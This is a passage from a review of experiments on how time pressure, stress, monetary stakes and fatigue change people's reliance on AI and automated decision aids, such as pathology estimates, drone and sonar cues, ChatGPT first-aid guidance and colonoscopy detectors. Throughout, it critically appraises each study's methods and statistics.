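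The smaller experiment, with 159 people, turned time pressure on and off every five minutes. Over-reliance on advice shown immediately was 51% without time pressure and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who had worked under time pressure kept hurrying after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Other experiments that test the same people with and without time pressure, including the 2020 luggage experiments and the letter search, may understate its effects for the same reason.

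Professionals also seem to lean more on advice when they hurry. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They made each estimate alone and then, after a two-week break, made it again with an AI program's estimate on the screen. For half of the images a ten-second timer ran and the picture blurred before it expired, though participants could still submit a late answer. The measure of reliance was

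reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

A reliance score of 0 means the pathologist kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the program's. If a pathologist first estimated 40%, the program gave 60% and the final answer was 50%, the score would be 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the timer to 0.55 with it. Rosbach and colleagues tested this difference with a paired t-test that looked only for an increase (p = 0.005). A test for a change in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.01, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

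The rise is harder to interpret. A person who ignores the program will still make somewhat different estimates two weeks apart, and the formula counts all of that difference as reliance. Time pressure probably makes estimates less consistent, which could raise the score without making people rely more on the program. The measure also doesn't distinguish moves towards good estimates from moves towards bad ones, and the program was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

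Rosbach and colleagues expected the timer to strengthen confirmation bias, which they measured as the tendency to accept a wrong AI estimate more readily when it resembles one's own mistake. This tendency appeared weaker under the timer, with a coefficient of 0.56 compared with 0.65 without it, but they report no test of the difference. The coefficient would fall in this way if hurried pathologists moved closer to whatever the program suggested.

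Time pressure can also lead people to ask for help more often. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) studied missile strike planning with 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants assigned missiles on different ships to a list of missions, either by hand or by calling up an automated plan. The automated plan always met the fixed requirements, such as the right warhead, but was usually not the best plan available.

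Participants had five minutes to plan in the unhurried version. In the hurried version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of calling up the automated plan were twice as high in the hurried version (95% interval 1.16 to 3.42). The quality of the final plans did not differ detectably, but with only 16 people, even a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed. The new orders also gave participants a new problem to solve, which may explain their greater use of the automated plan as much as the shortage of time does.

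Some of these participants were too rushed to use the aid at all. Several told Boussemart and colleagues afterwards that they should have called up the automated plan when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The best plan made under time pressure came from a participant who called up the automated plan, judged it good enough and made a small adjustment.

These accounts fit the findings of *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), which separately varied how long people could study a problem and how long they then had to make a final decision with an AI suggestion. People were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of having less time to study the problem depended on the task. It takes time to absorb advice that conflicts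 with one's own view, and people tended to keep their first answer. A deadline may therefore increase reliance if it leaves people less time to study the problem themselves, and reduce it if it leaves them less time to consider the advice.

### Changing when the advice appears

Showing advice at once inclines people to accept it, so one remedy is to make them answer first. In the alien puzzles, people under time pressure who answered before seeing the advice adopted 44% of the bad recommendations, compared with 59% for those who saw it at once. The two groups were about equally accurate.

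The remedy slowed people down, however. Hurried participants took 55 seconds per alien when they had to answer first and 41 seconds when they did not. At those speeds, a doctor would treat about 22 aliens in 20 minutes instead of 29. Whether fewer accepted errors justify leaving seven more patients untreated depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. An air-defence crew with ten seconds may not have time to answer first.

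Delaying advice might be worthwhile only for some people and some cases. In another group, Swaroop and colleagues randomly varied whether participants received advice at once, after a first answer, or not at all for each alien. On hard puzzles, the hurried participants who tended to over-rely on the advice were right 55% of the time when it came at once and 70% when it came after their first answer. The others gained nothing from the delay. People who over-relied in the first half of the session mostly did so in the second half too, so a system could in principle identify them and delay their advice. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups, and it needs repeating.

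Showing the advice only when it contradicts the person takes less time. In one experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants who worked this way kept their first answer in 84% of cases when it was right and the advice was wrong, but in only 41% of cases when it was wrong and the advice was right. Together with how often each contradiction arose, these figures imply an error-catching rate of about 62%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two ways of presenting advice. The experiment did not compare deadlines, so it doesn't show whether people would be as discerning in a hurry.

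Giving people more time with the advice has had mixed results. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which more time made people less likely to stay close to the AI's suggestion and more likely to use their own knowledge. They also cite a study by Levy and colleagues in which people annotating clinical text spent longer on cases where the recommendation was wrong, but were still less accurate on them than on cases where it was right.

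Longer thought can also make people more sceptical of all advice, good and bad. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice. Nobody assigned them to take longer, so difficult cases may have caused both the slowness and the doubt. If a forced delay did have this effect, it would lower average accuracy with a reliable aid, because far more of the aid's advice is right than wrong. The delay could still be worthwhile where accepting one wrong label would be disastrous.

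### Showing the aid's reasoning and confidence

Another approach is to make the advice quicker to check. An aid is more transparent when its display shows more of how it reached its recommendation. Tatasciore and Loft tested this approach in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each mission. The 12-second limit was tight, since people took longer than that on average in Gegoff and colleagues' unhurried version of the task.

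The shorter limit made people less accurate in accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and they reported a heavier workload. A more transparent display improved their accuracy, including under the shorter limit, so it is still worth having when time is short. However, it did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, with a limit of 25 seconds per mission and an aid that was right 75% of the time. The simpler of two displays showed how much weight the aid gave to speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller one also showed each vehicle's scores as bar charts, with symbols for the weather and other conditions that the aid had taken into account. If the aid had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol would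 be missing from the chart.

With the fuller display, participants accepted 91% of the right advice, up from 86%, and decided about a second faster. But they rejected almost the same share of wrong advice, 73% compared with 72%. The display therefore produced nearly four more correct decisions per hundred missions, almost all because people trusted good advice more. People with 25 seconds made little extra use of the on-screen clues that could have exposed the aid's errors, and a tighter deadline is unlikely to make them use those clues more.

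Tatasciore and colleagues also tested a confidence display, which should suit people in a hurry because it shows where checking is most useful. For about half of the students, the aid accurately labelled each recommendation either "highly confident", meaning right 90% of the time, or "somewhat confident", meaning right 60% of the time.

The students used the labels but scored about the same as those without them. They spent about 12 seconds on recommendations labelled "somewhat confident" and 10 on those labelled "highly confident". They rejected 74% of wrong advice with the lower label and 64% with the higher one, but they also accepted slightly less of the right advice when the label was lower, which offset the gain. The labels shifted the students' response bias from one mission to the next without improving their sensitivity.

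Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which McGuirl and Sarter found a similar habit among pilots making decisions about ice on an aircraft. Pilots who could see the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right. That rule is quick to apply, so people may be more tempted by it when time is short. The students all had the same 25-second limit, so it is unclear whether a confidence display would help or harm under a tighter one.

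### Language-model assistants and longer deadlines

People use chatbots built on language models to read, summarise and draft, as well as to get a verdict. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors, decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, and explain their reasons in an essay. The evidence was in seven documents, some of them biased or irrelevant.

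Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes; people without a time limit had taken about 20 on average. Some participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) for all or part of their time. Essays earned points for making valid arguments, citing the documents and judging how far to trust them, and lost points for invented facts, repetition and writing errors.

| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
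|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third of the time | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| None | 2.8 | 5.8 |

People who had the chatbot from the start got the highest essay scores when they had 10 minutes, but people who began on their own scored highest when they had 30. This overall reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the differences between individual groups are less certain. In the 10-minute groups, early or continuous access was significantly better than late access, but not significantly better than having no chatbot. In the 30-minute groups, none of the differences in scores was significant. The firmest result is that extra time greatly helped people who started alone and did little for those who started with the chatbot.

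This result complicates the case for making people think first. In the alien puzzles, a first answer took less than a minute and left time to consider the advice. Here, people with 10 minutes and late access had only about three minutes with the chatbot, and 38% of them said they could not use it effectively. This group did worse on average than people who never had the chatbot. When the deadline is very short, people don't seem to have enough time to form their own judgement first and then make good use of the aid, at least when forming that judgement means reading seven documents.

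Zhi and colleagues found no case in their testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so their experiment tested how much a good assistant helps under a deadline, not whether hurried people catch its mistakes. The results still give some reason to worry that they would miss them. Among people with 30 minutes, those with continuous access to the chatbot later recalled the main points of about two documents on average, compared with three for those without it, and were worse at judging which sources to trust. People with only 10 minutes recalled about two documents with or without the chatbot, so they would have had little knowledge of their own to help them spot a false summary.

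## What acute stress and high stakes do to trust in an aid

A deadline leaves less time for checking an aid's advice, whether or not the person feels stressed. Acute stress might also change how people use an aid, even without time pressure. It could weaken working memory and so make checking harder, leading people to accept more advice, both good and bad. Or it could make them warier, so that they reject more advice, including good advice.

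Most experiments on the question are small. If a study compares two groups of n people, it has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about

d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

where d is in standard deviations. Stress lowered working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations in the meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues. To detect an effect of that size on people's use of an aid, a study would need about 390 people in each group.

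### A reliable partner and an unreliable one

McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, studied stress without a deadline. They recruited 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, 75 of them on active duty. About half took the Trier Social Stress Test and the rest took a mild version of it. The full test did raise stress, as that group's cortisol was nearly one standard deviation higher than the other group's afterwards.

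Participants then guessed whether the next number in a sequence would be 1, 2 or 3, saw an AI partner's answer and gave a final answer. Every ten trials they switched between two partners, ALEX, which was right 90% of the time, and SAML, which was right 60%. The experimenters had told them that both were right about 90% of the time, so they had to discover SAML's lower accuracy for themselves. Everyone earned 40 cents for each correct answer, but only half knew this and could watch their earnings on the screen.

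When participants disagreed with their partner, they switched to ALEX's answer much more often than to SAML's. Stress had no significant effect on how often they switched to either partner's answer, although McGuire and Bernkopf had predicted that it would increase reliance. COVID closures kept the sample smaller than planned, at about 40 people per group, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

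The abstract nevertheless reports that stress affected reliance on the better partner. That claim comes from a separate analysis of the 63 men. Among the 31 men who did not know about the payment, those under stress relied on ALEX less than the calm men did (p = 0.034), the opposite of what was predicted. This is weak evidence because it comes from one of several comparisons within a subgroup. The 17 women were too few to show whether women respond differently.

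*The Effect of Stress on Reliance Decisions*, the team's earlier account of the design, also examined whether stress stops people from learning from feedback. Stressed participants still learned to prefer ALEX. But everyone had completed 20 practice trials with each partner before the stress began, so some may already have noticed which partner was better.

The only sign of poorer learning again comes from the men. Stressed men who knew about the payment relied on ALEX 27 percentage points more than on SAML, while those who did not know relied on it only 10 points more. The payment may have made the men who knew about it more attentive. It may also have given them better feedback, since the earnings shown on their screens rose with every correct answer.

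McGuire and Bernkopf treat reliance as well judged when it is close to the partner's reliability, as it was with SAML, whose advice the men followed in 51% to 60% of disagreements. That is a poor standard. Participants and partners disagreed on 56% of trials, and the partners were right 75% of the time on average. Let p be the share of first answers that were right. If people and partners made their mistakes independently, and each wrong number was equally likely, then

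0.44 = 0.75p + ½ × 0.25 × (1 − p)

which makes p about 0.5. Someone who is right half the time would do better to adopt all of SAML's answers, unless they can tell which of their own are sound. The reliance figures also combine right and wrong advice, so they do not give an error-catching rate.

People generally took longer to reject a partner's answer than to accept it, which McGuire and Bernkopf interpret as more careful thought. But final answers took little more than a second on average, and the drift-diffusion model predicts the same pattern without any extra care. In that model, if advice moves a person's starting point closer to one answer, they need more evidence to reach the other, which takes longer.

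The stressed group rated both partners as more trustworthy than the calm group did (p = 0.009), but did not rely on them more. Participants also played a game in which they chose how much money to entrust to each partner. The amount they entrusted to ALEX explained only about 4% of the variation in how much they had relied on it.

### Trust and acceptance in an imagined emergency

Another experiment found the opposite effect on trust, again with no detectable change in behaviour. Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026), in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, divided 36 people into three groups. Each group read a different account of a COVID emergency, from mild to severe, and spent three minutes imagining themselves in it. They then planned a day in quarantine, stocked supplies for themselves and did the same for a group. After each choice, an AI adviser called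 NAO recommended an option, and participants could change their minds.

Skin conductance, which increases with sweating, rose significantly only in the group given the most severe account. On a seven-point scale, this high-stress group rated its trust in NAO at 3.7 on average, compared with 4.7 in the low-stress group. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted advice that conflicted with their first choice.

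The experiment had only 12 people in each group, however, so it could reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation. When stocking supplies for a group, the high-stress participants accepted 55% of conflicting recommendations and the low-stress participants 30%. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the 95% interval for this 25-point gap is roughly −4 to 54 points, so the gap could reflect chance or a very large effect of stress.

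Half of the high-stress group said in interviews that they were more open to NAO's advice when choosing for other people, because they thought it knew better what most people need. The choices had no right answers, so nobody can say whether following the advice helped.

Yang and colleagues also used light sensors on the head to measure blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning and self-control. When participants decided alone, activity rose significantly at 9 of the 19 measuring points in the high-stress group and 3 in the low-stress group. When NAO advised them, it rose significantly at 4 points in the high-stress group and 7 in the low-stress group.

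Yang and colleagues suggest that the drop in the high-stress group reflects its lower trust in NAO. It could equally mean that stressed people left more of the thinking to NAO, which fits the interviews better. Counting the points where each group's activity rose also doesn't directly test the difference between groups.

Stress may have raised trust in one experiment and lowered it in the other for several reasons. The Naval Postgraduate School participants could see their partners getting answers right, whereas NAO's advice could never prove correct. The participants also differed, and *Leading the Convoy* found that military personnel and civilians experienced the same simulated situation differently and made different decisions. With samples this small, one or both effects could also be due to chance.

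Even a real change in trust need not change behaviour. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), people identified colours with an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The two groups reported similar trust throughout, but their use of the aid rose and fell with its reliability.

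### Money at stake

Performance pressure is the pressure to do well because the result has consequences for the person. Experimenters can't put volunteers' lives at risk, but they can make mistakes expensive. Haduong and Smith (2024) did this in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, using a task that matters little in itself. They asked 302 online participants to judge whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people can do only slightly better than chance without help. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI system's verdict and could then change their answer. The verdict was right for half of the reviews.

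Each participant worked under three payment schemes, with eight reviews in each:

| Scheme | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Earns $0.50 | Costs nothing |
| Payment pressure | Earns $0.50 | Costs $0.80 |
| Time pressure | Earns $0.50 if given within 30 seconds | Costs nothing |

When people were threatened with losing money, they spent 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their final accuracy hardly changed. The threat's effect on how they used the advice depended on the explanation they saw. People who saw no explanation became 6% less likely to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it. Those who saw a written explanation from ChatGPT became 8% less likely to do so, and 5% less likely to accept advice that would have corrected a mistake. But when the screen highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict, the threat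 made people more willing to accept corrections and no more likely to give up right answers.

An earlier version of the paper, *Raising the Stakes*, had a title stating that performance pressure "improves" AI-assisted decisions. For a new experiment in the later version, Haduong and Smith predicted that the threat of a loss would help people tell good advice from bad, but the results did not support this. Pressure helped with one kind of explanation and did harm with another, so "influences" describes the findings better.

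The 30-second limit did more harm. People spent about 20 seconds on each review under the limit, down from about 30 without it. Those who saw ChatGPT's explanations became significantly less likely to accept right advice and to reject wrong advice. Haduong and Smith compare this to choking, in which anxiety about performing well makes people perform worse.

The study took no physiological measurements, so nothing confirms that participants were anxious. About 100 people saw each kind of explanation, and all of them worked under all three schemes, so the sample was large enough to detect a fairly small average effect. However, each person's scores were very imprecise, because each had only about two chances under each scheme to keep a correct first answer despite bad advice.

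The lack of feedback may explain why higher stakes did not help. Haduong and Smith told participants whether they were right only during two practice reviews, so participants could not learn afterwards when to distrust the AI, however hard they tried. In the Naval Postgraduate School study, people who knew about the payment could watch their earnings grow, and they judged ALEX's reliability more accurately than people who did not know about it.

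*The Effect of Automated Agents on Individual Performance Under Induced Stress* (Singh and Ramchurn, 2023) also combined money with time pressure, but its automated agents competed with participants rather than advising them. At the University of Southampton, 32 people spent six minutes moving numbered blocks around a spreadsheet while three automated agents did the same. Beating the agents raised a participant's payment from £10 to £20. People facing slow agents moved more blocks as time ran out, while those facing fast agents showed no significant change.

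Singh and Ramchurn conclude that the agents made people focus narrowly on immediate concerns. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because it counted only the blocks that people moved. Practice could also explain why people sped up. The experiment included no bodily measure of stress, and with 16 people facing each kind of agent, it could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. Because the agents gave no advice, the results can't show whether stress changes trust in an aid.

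Virtual reality may be a better way to raise the stakes, because a virtual fall is probably closer to physical danger than losing 80 cents is. *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* describes a task that people do at different virtual heights, where a mistake can make them fall. A first check of the method found medium to large effects. Researchers could use the method to test whether people at greater heights catch fewer of an aid's errors.

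### Following voice instructions in an emergency

In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response* (Grace, Son and colleagues, 2025), 25 people with no first aid training took part in a simulated medical emergency. Each entered a cubicle and found a mannequin bleeding from a deep shoulder wound. A research assistant pumped the fake blood in pulses, as if from an artery. A phone rang, and ChatGPT answered as an emergency call taker. The experimenters had instructed it to ask one question at a time and keep each reply under 30 words.

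Trained evaluators scored the first aid from 1 to 5. Five people scored 3 or more, meaning they controlled the bleeding. The other 20 did not use gauze, did not press firmly or did not keep pressing. This matches the reported 80% failure rate, though with a sample of 25 the 95% confidence interval is about 61% to 91%.

The experiment had no unaided control group, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed. Other studies suggest that many people would have failed without it. In *Effectiveness of a Haemorrhage-Control Task Simulator for Training Nursing Students*, only half of a group of final-year nursing students could control simulated bleeding with a tourniquet before training. The paper cites two earlier studies in which success rates among healthcare students were below 66% and below 24%. The wounds, equipment and scoring differed, so these figures are only a rough guide to how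 the 25 would have done without ChatGPT.

Some of ChatGPT's instructions were poor. It told only 72% of the participants to maintain pressure on the wound, and it told or asked about half to reposition the victim, which can sometimes do harm. In one call, the participant reported that the bleeding was not slowing, and ChatGPT later said goodbye to her after telling her to stay on the line until help arrived.

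But poor instructions can't explain all the failures. Among those who failed, 95% were told to use a cloth and 95% were told to apply pressure. They may have missed an instruction, pressed too gently or stopped too soon, and ChatGPT could not see what they were doing.

Participants could fail the first aid task and still be confident in ChatGPT's guidance. Those who failed trusted it about as much as those who succeeded, with average ratings of 18.6 and 18.0 out of 25. One participant gave it the maximum rating and received the lowest first aid score, while the person with the best score gave it 14. Only five people succeeded and 20 failed, so the experiment could have missed a large difference in trust between the two groups.

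Grace and colleagues did not measure stress in the body, and participants rated their workload as only moderately high, at 58 out of 100. The experiment therefore shows that untrained people can trust an AI system while failing at an urgent task, but it does not show that stress caused either the trust or the failure.

The sessions took place in early 2024, and AI guidance has since improved. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes ChatCPR, which beat human dispatchers in every comparison based on recordings of real emergency calls. Those comparisons tested the quality of the instructions, and frightened bystanders might still struggle to follow good ones.

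### Training for stress

Stress-exposure training aims to prepare people for emergencies. Trainers explain what stress feels like and how it affects performance, then teach ways to cope, such as controlled breathing and deciding what to attend to first. Trainees then practise these skills in increasingly stressful exercises.

The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Saunders and colleagues (1996) of 37 studies of stress inoculation training, from which stress-exposure training developed. It found that trained people were less anxious and performed better under stress. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) found that the benefits of stress training carried over to a new kind of stress and a new task.

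The US Navy studied both training and decision aids in a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype aid from the programme. The evidence from Saunders and Driskell concerns anxiety and task performance, so it does not show whether stress-exposure training would help people catch an AI aid's errors.

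Training crews to stay calmer under stress could make them better or worse at catching an aid's errors. Calmer people should have more working memory free for checking advice, but if they train with an aid that is almost always right, they may also learn to accept its advice without checking. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some crews to the training, putting all crews under stress, confirmed by a bodily measure, and comparing how often they catch errors from an aid that is sometimes wrong. The training exercises should include wrong advice, and trainers should tell crews afterwards which advice was wrong so that they can learn to spot it.

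## Fatigue and sleep loss

Fatigue builds up more slowly than fear or haste. Someone on a night shift is often short of sleep, awake at the wrong time for their body clock and many hours into the same task, so researchers have to separate these factors to find out which of them impairs judgement.

### Lost sleep, the body clock and time on task

Most predictions of alertness are based on the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély's two-process model. The need for sleep grows the longer a person stays awake, while the body clock raises and lowers alertness over each 24 hours. In the early hours after a missed night's sleep, both lower alertness. Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, cite a meta-analysis in which sleep deprivation did about three times as much harm at night as by day.

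Sleep loss most clearly harms vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. In the standard test, the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, a person responds as fast as possible each time a signal appears. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) gave it to students who had been awake for more than 20 hours. Their average response took 309 milliseconds, compared with 293 in a daytime session, and the slowest tenth of their responses took 446, compared with 417.

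The body clock can impair vigilance even when nobody has stayed up all night. Clegg and colleagues tested students at either 5 am or 5 pm on a screen with four tasks running at once. The students noticed 85% of red warning lights in the afternoon and 64% in the early morning, though only when another of the tasks was at its hardest. They did the other three tasks about equally well at both times. (Anyone who has to reach a laboratory by five has probably lost some sleep too, so the separation isn't perfect.)

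Rested people also become less vigilant the longer they spend on a task. Most of the decline usually comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes, according to *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019).

The meta-analysis that Clegg and colleagues cite found that sleep loss impaired performance much less on complex tasks than on simple tests of reaction time and vigilance. *Sleep, time, and space* describes an experiment by Wong and colleagues in which nine volunteers stayed awake for 28 hours and still got better at a simulated spaceflight task, because they were learning it. An interesting task may also rouse people enough to offset their tiredness.

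Adapting to change seems to be an exception. Ferguson, in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, describes a Washington State University experiment in which people had to adjust when circumstances changed. *Sleep loss hinders decision making in high risk situations* reports that 13 of the 26 participants went 62 hours without sleep. The sleepless group adapted poorly. Someone using a decision aid faces a similar problem when the aid has been right all night and then gives wrong advice.

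### Whether tired people check the aid

Reichenbach and colleagues found that tired people were less likely to accept whatever the aid recommended. They had expected that tired people might do this more often, to save effort.

Thirty-two engineering students ran a simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an aid named the cause, and the student could check this against the system's readings before ordering a repair. For half the students, the aid only gave the diagnosis, while for the other half it also carried out all the repair steps once the student approved. Everyone worked one session by day and another from 4 am to 8 am after more than 20 hours awake. The aid was right about every fault until near the end of the second session, when it gave its first wrong diagnosis. The second session was at night for half the students and during the day for the others.

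Only 1 of 16 students accepted the wrong diagnosis at night, compared with 7 of 16 during the day. The tired students had also checked more thoroughly all along. They opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% during the day, and spent about three seconds longer on each fault.

The difference in accepted errors is based on one wrong diagnosis per person, and an exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.04. Still, the difference fits the extra checking, and Reichenbach and colleagues plausibly explain both by suggesting that people who know they are impaired may take more care over the most important task and neglect others. At night the students rated their effort higher and were slower to answer a routine prompt. The experimenters had also warned them to check the aid's diagnoses, and the work was light enough to leave time for it. A tired operator with forty tracks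 to watch may have no attention to spare for checking.

Clegg and colleagues used the same simulation for their 5 am and 5 pm sessions, with 49 students. Again the early-morning group checked more, both before the aid's first wrong diagnosis and in response to it. But this time only 17% of the repairs that students ordered were correct when the aid was wrong, with no detectable difference between morning and afternoon. When the aid was right, 89% were correct, and later, when it gave no diagnosis, 66% were. Wrong advice seems to have been worse than none, although by the time the aid stopped giving diagnoses, the students had already learned that it could fail.

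Training may explain why extra care helped in one experiment and not in the other, since checking the right readings only helps someone who knows what they mean. Reichenbach's students had practised for four hours and passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand, while Clegg's participants had about 40 minutes of instruction and one short practice run.

Boredom, unlike lost sleep, may lead people to stop using the aid. In Wohleber's experiment, 131 students were in charge of four simulated drones for two hours and were deliberately given little to do. In the harder of two image tasks, an aid marked the tanks it classified as enemies and recommended whether to authorise a strike, and the student had 20 seconds to confirm or change the recommendation. The aid was right 86.7% of the time for about half the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

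Students confirmed fewer of the aids' strike recommendations over time, especially those from the less reliable aid. With that aid, their accuracy held for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see on the map that the mission was nearly over. The recovery suggests that the decline was due more to a loss of interest than to a loss of ability.

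Fewer confirmations could mean that students had become better at spotting bad advice, but the drop in accuracy tells against this. With r, a and d as in the team-accuracy formula, and only two possible answers,

share confirmed = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − d)

Adding this to accuracy gives 2 × r × a + (1 − r), which does not depend on d. If accuracy and confirmations both fall while the aid's reliability stays the same, a must have fallen, so students were rejecting more of the aid's *right* advice. Wohleber suggests that tired students stopped judging the aid's output because it had become an extra chore. They may also have lost patience with the aid's repeated mistakes, since they were using it throughout the two hours in which they grew tired.

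### Confidence after a night awake

Students are a poor guide to how trained operators behave when tired. The best evidence on trained operators comes from *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), a study of US military personnel whose job includes searching sonar images of the seabed for threats. The work is slow, and an operator may scroll through an entire survey and find nothing, often after a long day on the water collecting the data.

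Forty-one people took part, and the analysis covers the 36 who had verifiably stayed awake. They arrived at 6.30 am and did four searches, starting at 7 am, 6 pm, 12.30 am and 7 am the next day, with no naps, caffeine or nicotine in between. Each search lasted up to three hours and contained five objects of the type participants were told to find and five threats of other types. Participants drew a box around anything suspicious, named its type and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

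Participants had an automatic cue in three of the four searches. It drew a dashed circle around possible targets for them to accept or reject, but it missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Its exact reliability is secret, but it stayed the same in every session. Half the participants did their one search without the cue in the first session, and the other half did so in the second. The night-time searches always included the cue.

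As intended, the night left participants sleepier and less alert. Average sleepiness on a nine-point scale rose from 4 in the two daytime sessions to 8 in the last one. Average alertness, measured by a sleep-tracking wristband of a type that can also be worn in the field, fell from 83 out of 100 on the first morning to 58 on the second. Scores below 70 indicate a high risk of errors from fatigue.

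| | Alert, no cue | Alert, cue | 00:30, cue | 07:00 next day, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False alarm rate | 80.2% | 82.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Sensitivity (A′) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Wrong cues accepted | – | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Right cues rejected | – | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Confidence as a guide (AUROC2) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Minutes taken | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |

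When people were alert, the cue had no detectable effect on how many targets they found or how well they told targets from other objects. When they were tired, detection with the cue did not get worse, and they worked faster and raised fewer false alarms.

The false alarm rate looks so high because of how Smith and colleagues counted correct rejections. The study credited operators with one only when they correctly labelled another type of threat or rejected a wrong cue, not when they correctly scrolled past miles of empty seabed. The same counting affects A′, a sensitivity measure related to d′ on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the score of 0.6 probably understates how well operators did.

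The experiment can't show that the cue protected tired operators, because nobody searched without it at night. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, operators kept up their performance through a similar night with no cue. Smith and colleagues therefore attribute the sustained performance to expertise and practice.

What did get worse was people's sense of when they were right. Confidence matters in this job because commanders use the ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a suspected threat. To measure how well confidence tracks accuracy, pick one of an operator's hits and one of their false alarms at random and compare the two ratings:

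AUROC2 = P(hit rated higher) + ½ × P(both rated the same)

A score of 1 means that every hit got a higher rating than every false alarm, and 0.5 means that the ratings carry no information. Suppose an operator rates two hits 5 and 3, and two false alarms 3 and 1. Of the four possible pairs, the hit has the higher rating in three and ties in one, so the score is 0.875. If the same operator later rates the false alarms 4 and 3, the score drops to 0.625. The number of hits and false alarms is the same, but the ratings are now less useful to anyone acting on them.

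Overnight, average confidence in hits stayed at about 3.6, while confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5. AUROC2 fell from 0.75 to 0.70, so a commander choosing between a true and a false report on confidence alone would be wrong 30 times in a hundred instead of 25. The evidence for this drop is moderate. The data are about five times as likely if there was a real change as if there was none (a Bayes factor of about 5).

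Fatigue is a plausible cause, and other research has linked sleep loss to inflated confidence. But participants raised fewer false alarms at night. If they stopped raising the least convincing ones, average confidence in the rest would rise even if nobody had become a worse judge. The fatigue condition also always came last, after hours of practice. Because participants did no unaided searches at night, it is unclear whether the cue increased or reduced the worsening of confidence judgements.

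Participants' trust in the cue fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale by the second morning, but they accepted and rejected its advice much as before. Attitude and behaviour also diverged in the stress experiments.

### Time of day in medicine

Researchers can study tired professionals in hospitals without keeping anyone up all night. In a colonoscopy, a doctor withdraws a camera through the bowel while looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. Computer detection systems mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes, and researchers can test whether these systems help more later in the day.

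*Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed two randomised trials, with 1,780 patients, at a hospital in Wuhan. It compared procedures that ended early in the morning or afternoon session with those that ended late. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' first three procedures of the day with their later ones, across 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal.

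| Adenoma detection rate | Unaided, early | Unaided, late | Aided, early | Aided, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, all aids | 13.7% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 22.1% |
| Lu and colleagues, polyp detector only | 13.7% | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
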